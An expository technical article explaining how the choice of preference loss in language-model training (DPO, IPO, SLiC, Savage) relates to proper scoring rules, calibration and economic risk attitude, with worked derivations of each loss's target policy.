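# How the choice of preference loss shapes a trained policy's risk attitude

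## What are a preference loss and a risk attitude?

Preference optimization is a late stage in training large language models. Developers take a model that has already learned to write from a large body of text and train it further on judgments about which of two answers to the same prompt is better. The judgments come from people or from another model. ChatGPT and Claude both went through this kind of training. Developers use comparisons because they are often easier to collect than expert-written answers.

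A preference loss assigns a number to the model's current behaviour on each judged pair of responses, and training adjusts the model to lower the average of these numbers. The losses in use differ in how strongly one judgment affects the model and in when that effect weakens. Risk attitude is a term from economics for how a person chooses between a sure thing and a gamble. Applied to a language model, it can mean at least three things, and a finding about one need not hold for the others.

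### Preference data

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes preference data as triplets of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The policy is the model being trained, treated here as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The reference policy is the model before preference tuning, usually after some training on example answers. It stays fixed while the policy changes and serves as an anchor.

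Each triplet records one choice by one rater on one day, and the choice could often have been different. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters judged 75 pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of cases. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called that answer much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. Different raters also disagree with each other. Jha found in *Whose Gold?* (2026) that two experts judging the same pair in MultiPref, a public dataset that allows ties, disagreed 50.1% of the time. Even on the easier pairs, where the experts agreed among themselves and so did the crowdworkers, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

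The natural quantity to model is therefore the preference probability η, the chance that a rater picks the first of two answers. It combines two kinds of disagreement that *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates: noise, such as a lapse of attention, and signal, which comes from differences in raters' beliefs or experiences. An η of 0.7 might mean that every rater wavers, or that three in ten raters firmly prefer the second answer. Even the value of η can seldom be recovered from the training data. In one of the datasets used in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), most comparisons had a single labeler, and a single label makes a narrow preference look like a clear one.

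### From a preference to a loss

Statisticians had worked on paired comparisons long before language models existed; Bradley, in *Paired Comparisons*, names food technology, marketing research and sports as the main fields of use. The model that bears his name and Terry's gives every answer y a hidden score, the reward r(y), and makes the preference probability depend on the difference between two rewards:

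η = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give an η of 0.5, a reward difference of 1.1 gives 0.75, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Adding the same constant to all rewards does not change η. The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that the judgments reflect a single ranking, so it cannot represent raters who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

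The older way to use these rewards, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. Developers first train a reward model to predict the raters' choices. They then train the policy to maximize the KL-regularized objective:

average of r(y) − β · KL(π, π_ref).

Here π is the policy and π_ref the reference policy. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over answers y drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart, and the coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this difference. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it saw in training, and without the penalty the policy would lose its variety and settle on single high-reward answers.

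Their own method, DPO, skips the separate reward model. The derivation takes four steps, for one fixed prompt.

1. Solve the objective. Setting its derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero, with the probabilities held to a sum of one, gives the best policy: π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z. The constant Z makes the probabilities add up. In the words of *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), the solution preserves the base policy while "exponentially tilting it by the reward".
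2. Turn the equation round to express the reward through the policy: r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Computing Z would take a sum over every possible answer, which is far too expensive.
3. Subtract the rewards of two answers. The term β log Z is the same for both and drops out, leaving r(y₁) − r(y₂) = βρ, where ρ = log(π*(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − log(π*(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)). Under Bradley-Terry, then, η = σ(βρ).
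4. Put the policy under training in the place of π*, let y₁ be the chosen answer and y₂ the rejected one, and make the recorded choices as probable as possible. That means minimizing the average of −log σ(βρ) over the data.

The margin ρ measures how much more the policy favours one answer over the other than the reference policy does. Training begins with the policy equal to the reference, so ρ starts at zero. If β is 1 and 75% of raters prefer the first answer, the matching margin is log 3, about 1.1, which means the policy's odds of giving the first answer over the second should be three times the reference policy's.

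The slope of the loss determines how strongly a pair affects the policy's update. For DPO, the slope with respect to the margin ρ has magnitude β · σ(−βρ), which is half of β at the start of training and about a twentieth of β once βρ reaches 3. Pairs that the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore have little effect, while pairs it orders wrongly have the most. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

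The recipe does not require −log σ. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) write the loss as f(βρ) for a general convex function f, which covers DPO's logistic loss, the squared loss and the hinge loss. They prove that the policy with the lowest possible loss is also the best KL-regularized policy for the reward that minimizes a loss with the same f. The theorem concerns the global minimum, and during training toward it, the restraint that a fixed dataset puts on the policy generally differs from the KL penalty in the original objective.

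### Three meanings of risk attitude

The most visible meaning of risk attitude is output concentration, or how much of the policy's probability goes to a few answers. In this sense, a policy is extreme if it gives nearly the same reply every time and hedged if it spreads its probability widely. Concentration is not always a fault. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the population holds, which a good model should be aware of but should not repeat in half of its answers about it.

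Confidence is a different matter. A forecaster is calibrated if the answers given with 70% confidence turn out right 70% of the time. To measure the departure from this ideal, researchers sort answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|.

Suppose a model gives ten answers. It states 90% confidence in five of them and gets three right, a gap of 30 percentage points. It states 50% confidence in the other five and gets two right, a gap of 10 points. Each bin holds half of the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.20. The model was overconfident in both bins, but the ECE would also be 0.20 if it had been underconfident by the same amounts, because the formula takes absolute values. Measuring boldness therefore also requires the sign of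 the gap.

A model can also get a perfect ECE without showing which of its answers to trust. The model above got five of ten right, so it would have scored a perfect zero by saying "50%" every time. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out this weakness and add that ECE depends on how the researcher draws the bins. They still recommend reporting calibration, and mention the average squared error of the stated probabilities as a proper scoring rule, a kind of score under which honest forecasts do best on average.

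They also distinguish several signs of a model's confidence: the probabilities it assigns to tokens, the percentage it states in words, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing to answer. These can disagree within one model. On a multiple-choice question, the token probability of the answer letter reflects both concentration and confidence, so a study that relies on it may be measuring both. A percentage stated in words is not tied to the spread of the policy's answers in this way.

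In economics, a risk attitude is an attitude to gambles. A gamble is a list of outcomes with their probabilities, and a utility function u gives the value of each outcome to the person choosing. Expected utility theory ranks gambles by the average of u over their outcomes (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, 2022). Suppose a coin flip pays $100 or nothing, an average of $50, and u is the square root of the money. The expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, which is also the utility of a certain $25, so this person would take any sure sum above $25 over the flip. The $25 difference between that amount and the $50 average is the risk premium, which HET Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion* defines as the most income an agent will forgo to avoid the risk. If u were the square of the money, the flip would be worth as much as a certain $71 or so,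 and if u were a straight line, it would be worth exactly $50.

In this framework, the curvature of u is the attitude to risk. An agent is risk-averse if u flattens out, risk-neutral if u is straight, and risk-seeking if u steepens. Zeckhauser and Keeler (1970), in *Another Type of Risk Aversion*, credit Pratt with showing that −u″/u′, the negative of the curvature divided by the slope, measures risk aversion locally. Dividing by the slope matters because the units of utility are arbitrary. Multiplying u by ten changes no choices, but it multiplies both the curvature and the slope by ten, so only their ratio stays the same. Some philosophers reject the framework and argue that risk aversion can be rational in ways expected utility theory does not allow, but the definition is precise enough to test a model against.

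A preference loss also has a curvature, but a more sharply curved loss does not necessarily make a more cautious model. The utility function takes an outcome, whereas f takes a margin, which compares two policies' probabilities. If the curvature of f affects a model's choices between gambles, it must do so through the policy that training produces.

### How the meanings come apart

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2. A policy that gives each answer a third of the time earns 0.7 on average. Moving probability to the first answer always raises the average, which reaches its maximum of 1.0 only when the policy always gives that answer. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) makes the general point that without a KL penalty, the policy with the highest average reward puts all its probability on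 the single best answer, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. If several answers tie for best, they could share the probability, but training tends not to leave it shared. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) shows why. In the paper's idealized model, if two answers are equally good and better than average, the one that starts out more probable receives the larger update, so the gap in probability grows.

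This policy is as extreme as possible, but it is also exactly risk-neutral about reward. An objective that averages rewards gives the same value to an answer that earns 1 for certain and an answer that has an equal chance of earning 0 or 2.

A different attitude to gambles would not have spread the answers out either. Suppose answer A always earns a reward of 50, and answer B earns 0 or 100 with equal chance. A policy that maximizes the average square root of the reward is risk-averse and gives only A, which averages 7.07 to B's 5. A policy that maximizes the average square is risk-seeking and gives only B, which averages 5,000 to A's 2,500. Both policies always give the same answer. Neither calculation involves stated confidence. A policy with one fixed answer to each question can still add "I am 60% sure" to some of its answers and be correct on about 60% of those.

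When a tuned model turns out extreme, overconfident or risk-seeking, the loss is only one possible cause. It is a plausible one because different functions f stop pushing the two answers in a pair apart at different margins, and some never fully stop. Another possible cause is weak regularization, which β controls. Under the DPO loss, a preference of 75% triples the odds of the favoured answer when β is 1, but multiplies them by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, when β is 0.1. These two causes are easy to confuse in an experiment. Tang and colleagues find that the best β can differ considerably between losses, so comparing losses at the same β may mean comparing them under different amounts of effective regularization. The third possible cause is the preference data. If raters favour answers that sound confident, a policy can learn to sound confident under any loss that fits their choices.

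## When does a scoring rule reward honest, cautious or exaggerated forecasts?

A weather forecaster who is graded by a formula may get a better grade by announcing something other than what he or she expects. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, called this "hedging" or "playing the system", and remarked that working out how a forecast will affect the grade is often easier than analyzing the weather. He proposed having forecasters state probabilities, and grading these with a formula under which forecasters gain nothing by misstating them.

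A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a grade. The theory of scoring rules is relevant to preference losses because it shows how much of a forecast's boldness can be due to the formula and how much depends on the forecaster's own attitude to risk.

### Why honesty pays under some rules

Take a yes/no event, such as rain tomorrow. The forecaster believes that it will happen with probability p and reports a probability q, which may differ from p. The rule gives a score of S(q, 1) if the event happens and S(q, 0) if it does not, and higher scores are better. The forecaster's expected score is

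p · S(q, 1) + (1 − p) · S(q, 0).

A rule is proper if, for every belief p, no report has a higher expected score than q = p. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse.

The Brier score, in the version that runs from 0 to 1, is one minus the squared error, so S(q, 1) = 1 − (1 − q)² and S(q, 0) = 1 − q². Multiplying out the expected score gives

1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

The forecaster controls only the last term, which is zero when q = p and lowers the score otherwise, so the rule is strictly proper. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 expects a score of 0.79 from reporting 0.7, 0.75 from reporting either 0.5 or 0.9, and 0.70 from reporting 1.

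The log score is log q if the event happens and log(1 − q) if it does not. Its expected value, p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q), has slope (p − q)/(q(1 − q)) in q, which is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above it, so the single maximum is again at q = p. On average, a misreport loses the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the belief and the report, the same measure RLHF uses to penalize drift. DPO's loss is a log score with the sign reversed and σ(βρ) as the report, and *DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces this part of DPO to the theory of proper scores.

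A model can get a perfect ECE by giving its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer, but a strictly proper score such as squared error rewards it more for distinguishing the better answers from the worse ones. The model in the earlier example got three of five answers right at 90% confidence and two of five at 50%, for an average squared error of 0.29. Saying 50% every time would make its ECE perfect and lower the error to 0.25. Saying 60% for the first five and 40% for the rest would also make its ECE perfect, but would lower the error further, to 0.24.

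Brier made a similar comparison with ten rain forecasts. He added up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scale runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst. The actual forecasts scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster with no skill who announced a 30% chance every time would have scored 0.42, and one who announced "no rain" with certainty every time would have scored 0.60, despite being right seven times.

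A proper scoring rule gives forecasters a reason to report their beliefs honestly, but those beliefs can still be wrong. Brier also tabulated a longer series of 85 forecasts. When the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained only half of the time, though they may well have believed their forecasts. A proper score penalizes such overconfidence after the fact, and forecasters who want a better score must use the record to correct their judgment.

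### Rules that reward exaggeration or caution

It might seem equally fair to give forecasters the probability they assigned to whatever happened: q if the event occurs, 1 − q if it does not. The expected score under this linear rule is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)q.

The expected score is a straight line in q, so when it slopes, it is highest at one end. The best report is 1 for any belief above one half and 0 for any belief below it. With a belief of 0.6, an honest report scores 0.52 on average and a report of 1 scores 0.60. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, show that the linear score also rewards exaggeration for continuous quantities such as temperature, where overstating the likelihood of the values one already considers most likely raises the expected score.

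In *Subjective Probabilities and Scoring Rules*, Nelson and Bessler (1989) tested whether people exploit an improper scoring rule, which can reward forecasts that differ from their true beliefs. They screened participants for linear utility so that attitudes to gambles would not distort the forecasts. The participants behaved as the theory predicts when they forecast over many periods, but inexperienced ones could miss the best strategy early on.

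Plain accuracy, which gives one point whenever the outcome rated more likely occurs, is a proper scoring rule but not a strictly proper one. A forecaster who believes an outcome has probability 0.6 earns 0.6 points on average by reporting 0.51, 0.6 or 1. An honest report therefore scores the same as a cautious or exaggerated one that favors the same outcome, so other pressures can determine how much confidence the forecaster states.

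An honest score can also lose its honesty when someone adds a term to it. The quantity q(1 − q) is the variance of the stated forecast, which is largest at one half and zero at certainty. If a designer adds c times this quantity to the Brier score, where c is a constant greater than −1, the best report becomes

q = (p + c/2)/(1 + c),

or whichever of 0 and 1 is nearer, if the formula gives a value outside that range. A bonus for uncertainty with c = 1 turns a belief of 0.9 into a report of 0.7. A charge for uncertainty with c = −0.5 turns a belief of 0.6 into a report of 0.7. At c = −1 the squared terms cancel and what remains is the linear rule. Statisticians have used a criterion of this kind to choose between models: it adds the variance of the predictions to their squared error. Gneiting and Raftery point out that a forecaster facing it would do best to name a single value and admit no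 uncertainty at all.

### The convex function behind every proper rule

The Brier and log scores belong to an unlimited family, and one construction produces all of its regular members. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy characterized the proper rules for finitely many outcomes in 1956, and in the 1970s Savage made such rules a foundation for the theory of subjective probability. Gneiting and Raftery give a rigorous form of what they call the Savage representation. For a yes/no event, a rule is proper exactly when some convex function G, a function that never bends downward, satisfies

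S(q, 1) = G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q) and S(q, 0) = G(q) − qG′(q).

Substituting the two formulas into the expected score gives G(q) + (p − q)G′(q), which is the height at p of the tangent to G at q. A convex function lies on or above all of its tangents, so no report has an expected score above G(p), and the honest report q = p reaches it. If G is strictly convex, each tangent touches it only once, so no other report ties with the honest one. Conversely, under any proper rule, the expected score of each possible report is a straight line in p, and the honest report always gives the highest value. The honest forecaster's expected score is therefore the maximum of a set of straight lines, which is a convex function of p.

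G(p) is the expected score of an honest forecaster who believes p. Reporting a nearby q instead lowers the expected score by about ½G″(p)(q − p)², so the penalty for a small misstatement is proportional to the curvature, the second derivative G″. For the Brier score, G(p) = 1 − p(1 − p) and the curvature is 2 everywhere. For the log score, G(p) = p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) and the curvature is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at p = 0.5 and about 101 at p = 0.99.

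A forecaster who believes 0.5 but reports 0.55 raises their expected loss by 0.0025 under the Brier score and 0.0050 under the log score. If they believe 0.94 but report 0.99, the increase is still 0.0025 under the Brier score, but 0.0588 under the log score. Reporting 0.89 instead of 0.94 raises the expected log loss by 0.0150, about a quarter as much as the overstatement.

Schervish, as summarized by Gneiting and Raftery, interpreted these weights in terms of the decisions that forecasts guide. Different users act at different probabilities. One road crew might salt the roads if the chance of ice exceeds 10%, and another only if it exceeds 60%. If a forecaster believes the chance is 0.5 but reports 0.7, the second crew salts when it shouldn't, while the first salts either way. A proper score adds up the harm from wrong decisions over all thresholds, and G″ is the weight on each threshold.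 The Brier score weights every threshold equally, while the log score puts most of its weight on thresholds near 0 and 1.

A forecaster who can state any probability and wants the highest expected score will report honestly under every strictly proper rule. The rules differ only in how much a different report lowers the expected score. The same holds for fitting a statistical model. Gneiting and Raftery note that if the model can represent the truth, maximizing the average of any strictly proper score leads to the true parameters as the data grow.

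Strictly proper scoring rules all favour the honest report, but they can rank inaccurate reports differently, which matters when forecasters cannot report their true belief. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability 0.9 but may announce only 0.75 or 0.99. The Brier score favours 0.99, whose expected penalty exceeds that of the honest report by 0.0081, compared with 0.0225 for 0.75. The log score favours the more cautious 0.75, with an excess of 0.072 compared with 0.144 for 0.99. A G that curves sharply near certainty therefore discourages overstatement only when the forecaster must choose among inaccurate reports.

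With more than two outcomes, the rules also differ in how they treat the wrong answers. The log score depends only on the probability given to the correct answer. The quadratic score, the general form of Brier's, also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. A student who gives the right answer 0.5 and one wrong answer 0.5 gets a lower quadratic score than one who gives the right answer 0.45 and splits the rest evenly between two wrong answers. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, checked how often this matters, using a multiple-choice exam in which 1,030 Stanford students stated a probability for each option. On single questions, the quadratic and log scores could rank the students noticeably differently, with rank correlations as low as 0.906. Over the whole exam, the correlation was 0.991.

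### A forecaster with an attitude to gambles

All of this assumes that the forecaster wants the highest average score. But any report other than one half is a gamble, since its score is higher under one outcome than the other. A forecaster with a utility function u will maximize the average of u(S), where S is the score, and this can change the best report even under a strictly proper rule.

If a forecaster believes an event has probability 0.6 and the score is one minus the squared error, an honest report scores 0.84 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster whose utility u is the square of the score is risk-seeking, and honesty gives an expected utility of 0.6 × 0.84² + 0.4 × 0.64² = 0.587. A report of 0.8 scores 0.96 or 0.36, which lowers the expected score from 0.76 to 0.72 but raises the expected utility to 0.605. For belief p and report q, the slope of the expected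 utility is 4q(1 − q)(3p − 1 − q), so the best report is 3p − 1, which is 0.8 here, and the forecaster reports 1 for any belief of two thirds or more.

If u is the square root of the score, the forecaster is risk-averse and moves the report toward one half, where the two payoffs are equal. The best report is about 0.575 for a belief of 0.6 and about 0.83 for a belief of 0.9.

The same result holds if the designer of the rule squares the score and the forecaster maximizes the average squared score. Honest forecasts remain optimal if the designer chooses a different convex G, but generally not if the designer applies a nonlinear transformation to the finished score.

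One formula covers every smooth, strictly proper rule. When the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1, it satisfies

q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) × u′(S(q, 1))/u′(S(q, 0)).

The reported odds equal the believed odds times the ratio of what a little extra score is worth if the event happens to what it is worth if it doesn't. When a risk-averse forecaster thinks the event likely, their score is higher if it happens, so extra score is worth less in that outcome and the reported odds are lower than the believed odds. The curvature of G cancels out of the formula because it multiplies both the gain in one outcome and the loss in the other when the report changes. For most utility functions, the rule affects the report only through the difference between its two payoffs, which is G′(q), and their level. Under exponential utility, only the difference matters.

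The size of the distortion depends on the forecaster's utility function and on the stakes. Bickel reports a calculation that Murphy and Winkler published in 1971, in which a forecaster with quadratic utility who believed 0.9 did best to report about 0.64. In Bickel's own calculations, which assume exponential utility, the distortions were small in many situations and smallest with the log score. He scaled the rules so that their scores matched for a correct claim of certainty and also for a uniform guess. On that scale, for a yes/no event, the log score's payoffs for the two outcomes are closer together than the quadratic score's for reports up to about 0.9, which helps to explain why the log score produced the smallest distortions.

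The effect can almost disappear when the stakes are small relative to the forecaster's wealth. If the forecaster already has 100 units of wealth and u is the square root of wealth plus score, the best report for a belief of 0.6 is 0.5998. On this account, small laboratory payments should hardly bias anyone's forecasts.

### What people do, and how to correct for it

Sonnemans and Offerman (2001), in *Is the quadratic scoring rule behaviorally incentive compatible?*, tested whether people's attitudes to gambles distorted their reports. Participants watched twenty tosses of a coin that was either fair or "false", with each toss of a false coin repeating the previous result with probability 0.7. They then stated the probability that the coin was false and were paid according to a quadratic scoring rule. Afterwards, they made nine choices from lists of gambles with known odds and the same payoffs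 as the scoring rule. If someone picked the gamble that matched a 70% report when the known chance was 80%, they would presumably shade their forecasts in the same way, so the researchers read that person's 70% report as a belief of 80%.

The corrections were small. In 79% of decisions the corrected belief was within five percentage points of the report, and the two averaged 60.3% and 60.8%. The correct calculation from the coin tosses gave an average of only 45.9%. By this measure, participants reported their beliefs fairly honestly, but those beliefs were wrong. The evidence is thin because 21 people took part and the researchers excluded three whose choices among gambles were inconsistent. In a second experiment, people who received a flat fee worked about as hard and judged about as well as people whose pay depended on the score.

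*A truth serum for non-bayesians* (Offerman, Sonnemans and two colleagues, 2009) found a clearer bias than the researchers' earlier work. In it, 93 people stated probabilities for events whose real chances they could work out, from 5% up to certainty. They reported one half in 15.3% of cases, though it was correct in only 5%. This is better evidence about the effect of the rule, because known probabilities make it harder to mistake errors of judgment for honest beliefs.

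A smooth utility function cannot explain such a cluster. At a report of one half the two payoffs are equal, so the ratio in the formula is 1, and only a belief of one half makes that report the best one. Loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, can explain the cluster. Under the quadratic rule, a report of one half guarantees a score of 0.75. Suppose a forecaster measures gains and losses from 0.75 and counts losses double. Raising the report slightly above one half creates a possible gain and a possible loss of nearly equal size, so it is worthwhile only if p exceeds 2(1 − p), that is, if the belief is above two thirds. By symmetry, this forecaster reports one half for every belief between one third and two thirds. This range does not depend on the size of the stakes, because even small losses count double.

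If the designer knows the forecaster's utility function u, they can make honesty the best policy again by applying the inverse of u to the score before paying it out, an idea Bickel credits to Winkler. For example, a forecaster whose utility is the square root of the payment would receive the square of the Brier score. Their utility would then equal the Brier score itself. But if the designer guesses wrong and the forecaster is risk-neutral, the same scheme would lead them to report 0.8 for a belief of 0.6. People may also give a 90% chance less weight than 90%. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* finds that a rule fitted only to such a person's utility function elicits these distorted weights, and that recovering the belief takes a further step.

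Offerman and colleagues instead correct the distortion after people report. They ask each person to report on events with known probabilities, fit a curve that maps true probabilities to reported ones, and invert it to recover the person's beliefs from later reports. The method doesn't assume expected utility theory, but measuring a curve for each person takes time, and the correction fails where the curve is flat. If someone reports one half for every belief in a range, researchers can't tell from the report which of those beliefs the person held.

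A third approach pays the forecaster with a lottery ticket for one of two prizes, and the score sets the chance of winning the larger one. Sandroni and Shmaya apply this principle to the Brier score. The forecaster's expected utility is the utility of the small prize plus the chance of the large prize times the difference between the two utilities, which is linear in the chance of winning whatever the shape of u. A forecaster who believes 0.6 has a 76% chance of the large prize after reporting 0.6 and a 72% chance after reporting 0.8, so both a cautious person and a gambler prefer to report honestly. Because the score has to serve as a probability, it must have a lower limit. The Brier score has one, but the log score falls without limit as a wrong forecast approaches certainty, so it can't be used this way.

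In a forecasting contest, a prize for the best score alone rewards exaggeration. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, use lotteries to restore honesty. Their argument does not need expected utility theory, only that forecasters prefer a higher overall chance of winning. But people may not combine the separate chances into an overall one. Sonnemans and Offerman cite an experiment by Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink which suggests that paying people in lottery tickets does not make them behave as if they were risk-neutral.

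## What policy does each loss aim at?

A preference loss has a best margin for every preference probability, much as a scoring rule has a best report for every belief. To find that margin, suppose training has unlimited data and reaches the lowest possible average loss. Any boldness in the resulting policy then comes from the loss, β, the reference policy or the raters, not from small samples or early stopping.

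Take one prompt with two answers. If a rater picks the first, which happens with probability η, the loss is f(βρ). If the rater picks the second, the answers trade places, the margin changes sign, and the loss is f(−βρ). With z as shorthand for βρ, the average loss is

η f(z) + (1 − η) f(−z).

At the minimum of a smooth loss the slope is zero, so the best z satisfies

f′(−z)/f′(z) = η/(1 − η).

The right side is the raters' odds of picking the first answer, and the left side depends only on f. Solving for z gives the link, the function that turns a preference probability into the best margin.

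### The best margin under each loss

For DPO's logistic loss, f′(z) = −1/(1 + e^z), and the ratio of slopes is e^z. The best z is therefore ln(η/(1 − η)), the logarithm of the raters' odds. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the same result and verifies that the average loss curves upward everywhere, so it has no other minimum.

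*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proposed a squared loss instead, in a method called identity preference optimization (IPO). The average loss, η(z − 1)² + (1 − η)(z + 1)², is smallest at z = 2η − 1, where its slope, 2z − 2(2η − 1), is zero. This margin grows linearly with η and never exceeds 1, whereas the log-odds have no upper limit.

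The hinge loss comes from SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration). Between z = −1 and z = 1, its average is 1 − (2η − 1)z. This is a straight line, so the minimum lies at one end of the interval, as it did for the linear scoring rule. If η is above one half, the best z is 1, whether 51% or 99% of raters prefer the answer.

| Loss | f(z) | Best z | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−z)) | ln(η/(1 − η)) | DPO |
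| Squared | (z − 1)² | 2η − 1 | IPO |
| Exponential | e^(−z) | ½ ln(η/(1 − η)) | None in common use |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | 1 if η > ½, −1 if η < ½ | SLiC |
| Savage | 1/(1 + e^z)² | ln(η/(1 − η)) | None in common use |

All five losses favour the answer that most raters prefer. Tang and colleagues point out that any smooth convex f that slopes downward at zero gives predictions with the correct sign, but that the sizes of the predictions can differ drastically from one f to another.

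The formulas hold only when β multiplies ρ inside f, and not all papers write the loss this way. Azar and colleagues use a coefficient τ and push the margin of each recorded pair toward 1/(2τ), so their τ is half of the β used here. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, write the IPO loss as (ρ − τ)², where τ is the target margin. A larger τ therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference in Azar and colleagues' version but lets it move further away in Agarwal, Dann and Marinov's. The 2025 paper also gives SLiC in its original form, which compares the policy's own probabilities without dividing by the reference policy's and adds a separate term to limit drift. The hinge entry in the table instead describes the version that Tang and colleagues built from the margin ρ. The Savage loss also has two scalings. *Boosting in the presence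 of outliers* (2015) gives the original as 1/(1 + e^(2z))², for which the best z is half the log-odds.

### Two answers and a uniform reference policy

Suppose the reference policy gives each of the two answers half the time. Then ρ is the trained policy's log-odds of giving the first answer, and its probability of giving that answer is σ(z/β). The table shows this probability at the minimum of each loss.

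| η | β | Logistic (DPO) | Squared (IPO) | Exponential | Hinge (SLiC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.983 | 0.881 | 0.884 | 0.99995 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.999999 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.99995 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | over 0.999999 | 0.99994 | over 0.999999 | 0.99995 |

At β = 1, DPO aims at a policy whose split between two responses matches the raters' split. The squared loss aims at a more hedged policy. The hinge loss aims at a policy that is less hedged than DPO's when the raters' preference is narrow (η < 0.73) and more hedged when it is wide (η > 0.73).

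Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 makes the target policy far more extreme under every loss. For an 80% preference, this change matters more than the form of the loss. Switching from the squared loss to DPO at β = 1 raises the probability of the preferred answer from 0.65 to 0.80, while keeping the squared loss and lowering β to 0.1 raises it to 0.998.

Part of the difference between the losses at equal β is a difference in scale. Close to an even split, the log-odds are about 2(2η − 1), twice the squared loss's best z. Halving β for the squared loss removes this difference, and Tang and colleagues get the same factor of two by approximating both losses near a margin of zero. At β = 0.5, the squared loss's target policy gives the preferred answer 0.60, 0.77 and 0.88 of the time, compared with 0.60, 0.80 and 0.99 for DPO at β = 1. The two policies are then nearly the same when raters are almost evenly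 split, and the squared loss's policy is more hedged only when raters strongly favor one answer. For the exponential loss, halving β removes the whole difference, because its best z is half of DPO's for every η. The exponential loss and DPO therefore have the same set of target policies, but reach each one at a different β.

The reference policy matters too. If 80% of raters prefer an answer that the reference policy gives only 10% of the time, its initial odds are 1 to 9. At β = 1, DPO multiplies those odds by four, to 4 to 9, so the trained policy gives the preferred answer only 31% of the time.

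### The same aim with a different shape

The Savage loss and DPO's logistic loss have the same best z for every η, but they are different curves. To see where they part, let q be the preference probability that a margin stands for, and suppose that a proper scoring rule with convex function G grades q. Taking the derivative of the Savage representation, with the sign reversed to make a loss, gives

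f′(z) = −(1 − q) · G″(q) · dq/dz.

The factor G″ comes from the scoring rule and dq/dz from the link, and a designer can choose the two separately. *The Convexity and Design of Composite Multiclass Losses* (2012) calls them two "knobs". The log score with the link q = σ(z) gives DPO's loss, whose slope is −(1 − q). The Brier score with the same link gives the Savage loss, whose slope is −2q(1 − q)². The Brier score with the linear link q = (1 + z)/2 gives the squared loss, which IPO uses, up to a factor of four, as long as z stays between −1 and 1. The Savage loss therefore shares its scoring rule with IPO and its link with DPO.

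The slopes differ most where the policy is badly wrong. At z = −5, the logistic loss has a slope of magnitude 0.99, close to its maximum, while the Savage loss has one of 0.013. DPO therefore strongly corrects a pair that the policy orders wrongly by a wide margin, whereas the Savage loss barely corrects it. *SPLBoost* (2017) notes that the Savage loss quickly becomes constant as z becomes more negative. This flattening also makes the loss non-convex.

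Many other curves would also work, because the link fixes only the ratio of the slopes at −z and z. A designer can draw almost any falling curve for positive z, and the ratio then determines the rest. *Boosting in the presence of outliers* derives a family of non-convex losses this way, and *An Analysis of Loss Functions for Binary Classification and Regression* (2023) lists five losses whose minimum gives the log-odds, of which only the logistic and a suitably scaled exponential are convex. In *On the Design of Loss Functions for Classification*, which introduced the Savage loss, Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos had already argued that relying on convex losses was unnecessary. They first choose the minimum expected loss for each probability, then derive the loss function from it.

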